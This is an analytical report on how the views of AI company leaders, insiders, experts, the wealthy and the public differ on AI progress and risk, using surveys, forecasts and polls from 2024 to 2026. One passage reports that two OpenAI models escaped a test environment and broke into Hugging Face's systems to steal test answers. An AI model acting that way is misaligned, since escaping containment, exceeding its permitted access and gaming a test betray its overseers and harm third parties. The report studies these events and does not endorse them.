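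Some of this difference seems to exist before people join the industry. Broockman and colleagues also surveyed students at Stanford, the university that produces the most founders of American technology companies. Computer science students were less supportive of regulation than biology students, although both groups were liberal on other issues. The computer science students had not yet become rich from technology, but they may have been thinking about their future careers.

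These results justify expecting AI leaders to be more hostile to regulation in general than ordinary people are. They are weaker evidence about leaders' views on safety rules for frontier models, because someone can want fewer rules about firing workers and more rules about technology that could kill everyone. Not all of the founders' unusual values favour recklessness. Founders were more likely than any other group to say that trade policy should put the well-being of people abroad ahead of that of Americans, and 44% of them agreed. People who care that much about strangers may also value humanity's future more than Grace's argument about ordinary people assumes.

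### The motives that AI researchers give

The journalist Jasmine Sun has talked off the record with researchers at the frontier AI companies, for about an hour each. She described what she heard in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026), *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*. Sun said many researchers believe AI could cure all diseases and make everyone rich, and that this would justify some harm along the way. Many also think someone will build superintelligence whatever they do, and that they can influence it best from the inside. Some want to secure money for themselves and their families before AI takes most jobs.

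The researchers Sun spoke to expected AI to destroy a great many jobs within a few years. When Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them had no idea. An ordinary person with the same beliefs might give the same reasons for continuing the work, so most of Sun's reporting fits the view that these are ordinary people in an unusual position.

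But Sun also met a few people who didn't mind if AI replaced humans in running the world, or preferred it. One told her he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. She doesn't think this opinion is common inside the companies, but she heard it from people she called prominent and influential. Even a rare opinion could matter a great deal if someone with a controlling vote held it. Sun's interviews can't establish how rare it is, because she spoke to a mixture of friends, acquaintances and strangers, and didn't count their answers.

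Sun also described how selection can continue after a company has started. In Silicon Valley, "doomer" is an insult for people who worry about AI and want to slow it down, and she believes it discourages young people from working on safety. She thinks technical safety research has suffered less than policy work or journalism, partly because respected scientists such as Hinton have warned about the risk.

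### Do AI leaders have "dark" personalities?

Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership at the Swiss business school IMD, made a harsher claim in *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), which IMD published just after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Altman. He discussed research on chief executives who are narcissistic, manipulative, abusive or overconfident about risk. He argued that such traits can help an ordinary technology company but are dangerous in someone who controls AI, and pointed out that the American military screens the people who handle nuclear weapons.

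Watkins gave very little evidence that any AI leader has these traits. He quoted Altman, from *The New Yorker*, telling the founders of one of his companies that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of a disaster such as an engineered virus or an attack by AI. This seems to show that Altman took catastrophes seriously, not that he was reckless about them. The article ends with forty statements for a psychological fitness test, but Watkins said the test was only an illustration, and he had no AI leader's answers to it.

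Researchers have some data on other executives. In *It's All about Me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. They estimated narcissism from indirect signs, such as the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report and how much more he earned than his deputy. The more narcissistic chief executives made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies had more extreme results, both good and bad. In *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 managers whose employers had chosen them for leadership training. About 4% reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with a common estimate of 1% for the public.

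That 4% amounts to eight people, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. Even if the figure is right, a forecaster who assumed that a particular AI leader was a psychopath would almost certainly be wrong. The Swedish results also fit poorly with the idea that companies mainly promote disturbed people, since future chief executives did best in an interview that rewarded emotional stability, though a charming manipulator might do well in such an interview too. No frontier AI leader appears to have published the results of a personality test. The claim that these leaders are "dark" is therefore a guess based on a modest tendency among other executives, and it shouldn't change a forecast much.

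### Leaders who feared AI before they built it

Several of the most important people in AI are exceptions to the selection argument, because they were worried about AI before most of the public had heard of the danger. Altman warned about superhuman AI before he co-founded OpenAI. Musk helped to found the company partly because he feared what Google would do with the technology. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind (now part of Google), said in 2011 that AI was his "number one risk for this century". Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to emphasize safety more.

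People who fear AI sometimes start AI companies, depending on what they fear. Someone who thinks nobody could control a superintelligent machine has a reason to stay out of the field, while someone who thinks a careful company could control it, and that a careless rival is about to build it, has a reason to build it first. For example, a founder might start a company because she believes that doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 20%, even though she is far more worried about AI than most people.

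Selection may therefore have little effect on how much danger leaders say AI poses. It should have more effect on how much they trust themselves and distrust their competitors, because those beliefs lead a worried person to start a company. An outsider should be most sceptical when a leader claims that the world is safer with his company competing to build AI.

The curse applies to these founders as well, since each of them adds another company that could make a mistake. In the worked example, a fifth independent company raises the chance that someone goes ahead with the harmful project from 50% to 58%. A more careful newcomer would raise it by less, but could bring it below 50% only by making the other four companies more careful.

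## The view that they differ because they know more

The people who run frontier AI companies can see much that outsiders can't, and on the third view, this explains why they disagree with the public about AI. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's leaders knew both things before the public did.

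Outsiders see finished models, but a chief executive can also see the tests that a model failed, the accidents that staff caught in time and the early results from its successor. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August 2026 and told reporters about it eleven days later, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Anyone who sees developments in a fast-moving field a few months before everyone else will reasonably hold different opinions about it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), whose reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies, calls it reckless to dismiss the warnings of people who see unreleased models.

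But insiders don't always learn things first. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models, one unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Altman said this was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and OpenAI paused testing while it improved its security, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

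In that case, knowing more made a leader more worried. Private reassuring evidence probably doesn't explain why leaders press ahead, though people sometimes assume it does. A company with proof that its models were safe would have a strong reason to publish it, since it would please regulators and customers. It has less reason to publish a frightening test result, so what the public hasn't seen is probably worse than what it has. This is only a presumption, because companies do publish some frightening results and might withhold a reassuring one to protect a trade secret.

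### What each group expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, has surveyed the same people about AI since June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also includes 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and about 1,400 members of the public.

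In the first three rounds, the public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%. For example, the median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Assuming that experts share the general population's views would therefore usually understate how much AI progress they expect.

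But people from the industry differed little, if at all, from the other experts. If access to unreleased models were the main cause, they should have differed more. The institute made 408 comparisons among the four groups of experts and found statistically significant differences in 32, or 8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This test is weak because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The rest probably had little more access than a professor.

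The leaders expect much faster progress than the panel does. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert forecast artificial general intelligence for 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Some of the gap comes from the panel's definition, which required an AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel to agree that it did. But no plausible adjustment for the definition would close the gap.

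The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert's answer for this scenario was 23%. This widely repeated figure is easy to misread as the chance that the scenario will happen, which is how the institute first reported it.

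The share of a panel expected to vote for a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. Someone who is sure that progress will be ambiguous, and expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23% even if they see no chance of a clear-cut rapid scenario. Someone who thinks there is a 51% chance of explosive progress, and otherwise expects almost none, has no obviously correct answer. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to describe the figure as an expected share of the panel. Critics also thought even the slow scenario, in which robots load dishwashers in some homes, assumed a lot of progress.

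In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they thought similar scenarios were. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The public gave rapid progress an 18% chance, more than the economists (14%) or the superforecasters (13%). The difference may only reflect a tendency for people who are unsure to spread their answers more evenly across the scenarios. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual US economic growth in the late 2040s.

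| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The public's expectations for the economy were closer to those of the AI specialists than the economists' expectations were.

Views also varied more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the AI specialists gave the slow scenario a chance of about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The economists disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they disagreed over what very capable AI would do to the economy, not over how capable AI would become. If they saw OpenAI's unreleased models, they might agree on how capable AI is, but most of their disagreement about growth would remain.

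People with similar expectations can also want different policies. The economists and the public gave almost identical forecasts of growth up to 2030, yet 57% of the public and 14% of the economists supported a government job guarantee. Economists may know more about job guarantees, but they didn't reach their opinion by expecting a different future for AI.

Karger and colleagues' results provide little evidence about chief executives. The team chose research and engineering staff, not executives, and mostly pooled them with the policy specialists. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, or 3%, completed the survey.

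### Who has been right so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 superforecasters and 80 experts together for several months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, which is some evidence against the view that people disagree because some of them haven't heard what the others know.

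The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI also achieved results on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading that the experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%.

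The people who knew more about AI made more accurate forecasts about it, although their forecasts were still too cautious. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who thought extinction likely had been as accurate about the near term as people who thought it very unlikely, so a good record of forecasting AI's abilities doesn't help us tell who is right about extinction.

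By 2026 the superforecasters had caught up with the experts. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

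Superforecasters have no access to unreleased models, so they probably caught up by following published results. The public could have read the same results but mostly hadn't. Much of what insiders know and ordinary people don't is therefore public information.

Access did matter on one question in that survey, which asked how long a task AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the best published figure was 1.5 hours, and all three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, put an early version of Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year. Anthropic had announced Mythos on 7 April, so its researchers could have guessed before the survey opened, about a month ahead of everyone else, that the record was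 about to fall.

The public and most experts underestimated how much AI would progress and how soon, but leaders have tended to overestimate it. Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which it did not. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fifteen months later Anthropic, which probably uses AI for programming as heavily as any company in the world, said that AI wrote more than 80% of its code. Amodei was right about where programming was heading but wrong about the date. Having more information doesn't explain why some of the best-informed people in the world expected too much too soon, but the optimism that leads people to start AI companies might.

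### Staff who know but don't decide

Leaders have more knowledge and more power than the public, so either could explain why they think differently. Comparing leaders with employees of frontier AI companies helps separate the two explanations, because many employees use unreleased models every day but very few can decide whether to build the next one. If knowledge explains what leaders think, their employees should mostly agree with them.

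On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow beyond anyone's power to understand or control them. They also said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

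By that evening the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Altman did not sign the statement, although he said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. Musk backed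 a slower pace seven weeks later, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

At Anthropic, the chief executive and many of his staff signed the same text. At Meta, Zhao appears more cautious than Zuckerberg. Zhao presumably knows the company's models better, while Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, so they could differ because knowledge makes people more cautious and power makes them less so. But Zuckerberg may simply have a more optimistic temperament, and two people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

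The signatories are also a poor sample of their colleagues. Thezvi reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories by the number of staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% of the three combined, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere from 4% up.

Some of those who didn't sign may never have seen the statement, or may have worried about their careers. Others may have thought it too strong or too weak. Soares objected that it described a good outcome as "not guaranteed" when many experts think there is a substantial chance it won't happen. Even the signatories disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for a coordinated slowdown "to survive", while his colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether one would ever be necessary.

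Most of these people risked little by signing, since two of the largest employers approved. People who resign give up more. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on the early stages of model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He therefore left without Anthropic stock, even though the company was already preparing to go public.

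His sacrifice makes it hard to believe that he was promoting Anthropic's shares, as cynics often suspect when insiders say that AI is dangerously powerful. He did, however, still own shares in OpenAI. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he was afraid of what competition would make it do later.

Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt locked in a race, while those at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He is only one observer, but if he is right, two groups with similar access to powerful models reached different opinions. Whom each company attracts and what colleagues say to one another may shape those opinions as much as what the models can do.

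Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as its developers intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. He later clarified that he thought current models were low risk but worried about future ones that improve themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

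Hubinger's number is less unusual than the reaction to it suggested. In a 2022 survey by Grace's group, AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control. Few of those researchers could have seen anything secret. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than theirs because he put the risk within ten years and left out outcomes short of extinction. But Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has given a range of 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Yudkowsky, who has no inside access, gives a far higher estimate. People's estimates of extinction risk don't seem to correlate with how much inside information they have about AI companies.

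Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, added that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they tend to be. This is the opposite of what would happen if authority made people complacent. Senior staff may worry more because they know more. But many of them joined Anthropic early, when worry about AI was a main reason to join, so the pattern could equally be a selection effect. Marks gave no figures, and nobody has published a survey of the staff by rank.

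Even a perfect survey of employees would not fully isolate the effect of knowledge, because many of them hold shares. In September 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic's planned listing could value the company at $2 trillion. An engineer may have no vote on the next model even though most of her family's savings depend on its success. Comparing staff with leaders can therefore show something about how power affects views, but much less about how wealth does.

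### Knowing the arguments

A person can know AI models very well without having read much about how they might become dangerous. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested whether this gap in knowledge affects experts' views on risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

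Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek things that help achieve them, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the ideas may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about safety, and the survey can't show which came first.

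Ignorance of this kind might explain why a typical AI researcher is less worried than Hubinger. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nearly all the leaders had heard the main arguments, it can't explain much about the leaders' views.

### How far to correct the baseline for knowledge

A forecaster should assume that AI decision-makers expect much faster progress than the public does. On the eight-hour software tasks, the experts' median date was seven years earlier than the public's, and company leaders usually expect faster progress than the experts, so seven years is a reasonable minimum correction for similar questions. A company's leaders may also know facts about its next model weeks or months before everyone else. Officials are a partial exception, because they depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them.

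For extinction risk, the evidence doesn't support a correction of any definite size, and it gives no reason to think that leaders have learned something comforting. If someone at Anthropic had discovered how to control superintelligence, Hubinger and Marks would be among the first to know, and both say that nobody has. A chief executive who goes ahead is probably relying on hope or on his opinion of his competitors, rather than on a secret proof that the technology is safe.

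## How the views of AI insiders, the rich and the public compare

Two people can expect the same progress from AI, yet one may look forward to it while the other dreads losing a job. Attitude surveys record whether people think AI will be good for them, what worries them and how strictly they want governments to regulate it. These answers are a better guide than forecasts to what AI decision-makers want, but most surveys cover researchers and the public rather than decision-makers.

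### AI experts and the public

In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work for at least one of 21 AI conferences.

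| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
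| Want more control over how AI is used in my own life | 57% | 55% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public, but they were less worried about only some things, mainly jobs and the loss of human contact. Even so, more experts than members of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers (62% compared with 33%). Both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too loosely than too strictly.

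Male experts were much more optimistic than female experts. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. The high share of men among the experts explains only part of the gap between experts and the public. Female experts were more optimistic than men in the public, and if half the experts had been women, instead of roughly a quarter, about 50% of experts would still have expected a positive effect.

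The experts might be hopeful because they know more, because hopeful people choose careers in AI, or because their salaries depend on AI. The survey can't separate these explanations. Where experts work does seem to affect one opinion. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies, which is still a large minority.

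A larger survey from the same summer had similar results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in 92 countries and compared some of the answers with polls of the British public. It found that 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of the researchers, thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. Yet when asked to pick harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

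O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to name their biggest worry. Only 3% named extinction or a similar catastrophe. The share rises to at most 8% if it includes everyone who mentioned losing control of AI or people losing their power to it. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common answers.

The other 92% did not necessarily rule out extinction. A researcher who puts the risk at 5%, the typical answer in Grace's 2022 survey, could still be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. The researchers also answered in June and July 2024, two years before insiders' warnings about automated AI research became front-page news. Fewer than 8% of those invited responded, so the results may not represent the field.

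Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But similar shares of industry researchers (43%) and academics (47%) wanted AI companies to train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, even though such a rule would be very expensive for the industry researchers' employers.

Another survey, by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), supports the idea that experts see more of both sides. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists thought that AI had both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. If AI leaders resemble these scientists, they may sincerely warn about AI while also being excited about it.

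### Billionaires on Time's list

Moreira and colleagues studied a group closer to the people who direct AI development. They compared 330 members of the American public with the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list, which includes chief executives and founders but also academics, artists and campaigners.

The researchers couldn't give the people on the list a questionnaire, so they collected hopes and fears from their interviews with Time. They chose 20 hopes and 20 fears and showed each participant from the public ten random pairs. Participants imagined themselves ten years in the future and picked the item in each pair that they wished society had spent money on. Their votes produced a ranking of all 40 statements.

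The researchers then calculated how high the public had ranked the statements that each group on the list mentioned. A group's score is the average position of those statements in the public's ranking, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, weighted by how often the group mentioned each one. For example, a group that mentioned a statement at 0.1 three times and a statement at 0.9 once would score (3 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 4, or 0.3. A group that chose its topics at random would score about 0.5, and a higher score means that the group cares about things the public doesn't.

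Billionaires were further from the public in their views than non-billionaires, and people working in Silicon Valley were also far from the public. People under 38 were closest, followed by academics. The oldest explanation for such a pattern is that wealth separates people from everyone else's concerns, but age may also explain part of the gap between billionaires and non-billionaires, because very few billionaires are under 38.

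A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the public voted anonymously on a fixed set of statements, whereas the people on the list were talking to a journalist about their own work. A founder who spends an interview describing how AI will make people more productive may be just as afraid of losing control of it as anyone else. How often someone mentions a hope is also a poor measure of how much they value it. With only eleven billionaires on the list, one or two talkative people could change the result.

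Moreira and colleagues contrasted the billionaires' enthusiasm for productivity, creativity and leisure with the public's fear of losing jobs. But the public ranked making people more productive and efficient seventh out of the 40 statements, one place below preventing AI from destroying humanity. The clearest disagreement between the public and anyone in the industry was over the fear that strict regulation would slow AI down, which somebody on Time's list held and the public ranked last.

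The study is therefore weak evidence that billionaires' priorities differ from the public's, and almost no evidence about how much risk billionaires would accept.

### Income among ordinary Americans

Polls of the public include very few billionaires, but they cover a wide range of household incomes. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,562 adults in April 2025 and another 1,397 in March 2026 for two national polls, both titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025, 2026). The table's columns on good and harm refer to AI's effects on people's day-to-day lives.

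| Household income | More good than harm, 2025 | More good than harm, 2026 | Very excited, 2026 | Very concerned, 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26% | 26% | 4% | 40% | 79% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 36% | 38% | 5% | 39% | 84% |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 49% | 37% | 7% | 39% | 83% |
| Over $200,000 | 60% | 52% | 16% | 31% | 76% |

Richer people were much more likely to expect AI to benefit them, but only slightly less likely to worry about it. In a 2026 poll, people in the richest households were four times as likely as those in the poorest to be very excited about AI. They were also less likely to be very concerned (31% versus 40%), but the poll included few of the richest households, so that difference could be due to chance. About three-quarters or more of every income group had at least some concern.

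Income made little difference to opinions about regulation either. In 2025, 65% of the richest group and 69% of the poorest thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In 2026, only 8% of the richest group believed the people developing AI represented their interests, compared with 5% of the poorest.

Other polls show that better-off people like AI more. In a Fox News poll in April 2026, 54% of voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). That 11-point gap is barely larger than the difference between polls. In the same month, 53% of respondents to Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026) had a favourable opinion, ten points more than in the Fox poll. Comparing better-off voters in the Fox poll with all respondents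 in the Echelon poll would therefore hide almost all of the income gap.

### Education, AI use and work

People in rich households are more likely than people in poor ones to have degrees and to use AI. Either of these differences, rather than money, could explain the pattern in the Quinnipiac polls.

Education can explain less than half of the gap between the richest and poorest groups. In 2025, 48% of people with a four-year degree expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 32% of people without one. Even if everyone in the richest group had a degree and nobody in the poorest group did, education alone would produce a gap of 16 percentage points, but the actual gap was 34.

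The link with AI use is stronger. Among people who used AI tools very often, 74% expected more good than harm, compared with 20% of those who never used them. The richest group was also more likely to use AI very often, at 35% compared with 10% of the poorest. If opinion depended only on how often people used AI, about 50% of the richest group and 34% of the poorest would expect more good than harm. This gap is again 16 points, about half the one Quinnipiac found. Graduates also use AI more, so the two explanations overlap, and adding them together would exaggerate how much they explain.

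People who like AI have more reason to use it, so the link between using AI and liking it doesn't show that use makes people like it. Changes over time suggest that it often doesn't. Between the two Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives rose from 44% to 55%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also reports a large rise in chatbot use since 2024, but more Americans still expect AI to affect them badly than well. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 23% of heavy users answered a question about AI's impact positively and 34% answered it negatively. Among people who didn't use AI, the figures were 11% and 46%.

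People who consider themselves well informed about AI seem to see both larger benefits and larger dangers in it, like the AI scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey. In March 2026, half of the Americans who thought they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be very excited about it (12% compared with 3%).

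Work may explain much of the remaining difference. In March 2026, 62% of employed people in the richest households used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% in the poorest. Someone who uses AI to write reports faster has a better experience of it than someone who encounters it only as a customer service chatbot or a possible replacement. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September poll, pessimism about AI was linked to expecting job losses, but not to age or party.

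None of these polls follows the same people as they become richer, so they can't show that money changes anyone's mind. The pattern can still help predict what a rich person thinks, but it doesn't justify predicting that an engineer would become more optimistic about AI if her shares made her a millionaire.

### A moving baseline

Public opinion has changed, so a forecaster who uses Pew's 2024 figures may overestimate how much the public likes AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the change was largest among people with household incomes between $100,000 and $200,000. The share of them who expected AI to do more good than harm in their lives fell from 49% in April 2025 to 37% in March 2026. Among the poorest households the share stayed at 26%, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

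In September 2026, Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the leaders of several companies called for a slower pace. Quinnipiac asked about these dangers later that month, for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

- 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Only 9% were opposed.
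- 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.
- 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all.

The warnings did not make people more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. The share who expected AI to do them more harm than good was 53%, almost the same as in March. Most adults already thought AI was advancing too quickly months before insiders called for a slowdown in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February, and YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in early May. In October it was 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

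The share of people who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question asked. When Public First asked 2,064 adults in mid-September about the risk that AI would destroy humanity, 17% thought it would almost certainly do so, 20% thought the risk was significant and 26% thought it was moderate (The Blaze, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). In a survey of 3,008 voters around the start of June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Most of the voters who feared extinction were therefore more concerned about other issues, like the researchers who named misinformation as their greatest worry.

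Answers to questions about benefits depend just as much on wording. About 45% of Americans agreed in July that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026). The public seems to like the discoveries AI might make more than its possible effects on their own lives.

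Comparing an AI leader's interview with a poll that asked a different question can therefore be misleading. If Altman says that AI could be catastrophic but will probably cure diseases, many members of the public would agree with both claims, even though he may sound very different from a public in which 53% expect more harm than good.

The officials who could stop AI companies may differ from the public more than the companies' leaders do, at least on how fast AI should develop. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. In the October poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Republicans were less worried about speed than Democrats, but about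 half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast.

### From $200,000 to a billion

The pattern among ordinary households cannot continue at the same rate up to billionaires. In the 2025 Quinnipiac poll, the share who expected AI to do more good than harm in their lives rose by very roughly ten percentage points each time income doubled. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion, earning a 4% return, would have an income of $800 million. That is more than eleven doublings above a typical household in the poll's top income group, assuming that household earned $300,000. Adding ten points for each doubling would raise the share from 60% to over 170%, passing 100% at an income of about $5 million.

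The share of people who expect AI to improve their daily lives must therefore stop rising with wealth at some point, and polls can't show where. Even a curve capped at 100% would predict that nearly every billionaire expects this improvement. That is probably true of people who own AI companies, but we could guess that without polls.

The likely causes of the pattern also level off well before a billion dollars. A person whose household income rises from $40,000 to $250,000 often moves to a different kind of job, with more education, more use of AI and less fear of unemployment. Going from $250,000 a year to a fortune of $20 billion changes these things little. It mainly increases how much of the economy the person owns, and a poll of ordinary households can't measure how that affects their opinions.

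Concern about AI differs little between the poorest and richest groups, with 79% of the poorest and 76% of the richest at least somewhat concerned. The best guess is that most billionaires are also at least somewhat concerned. This guess is very uncertain, but the figures give no support to the idea that rich people don't worry about AI.

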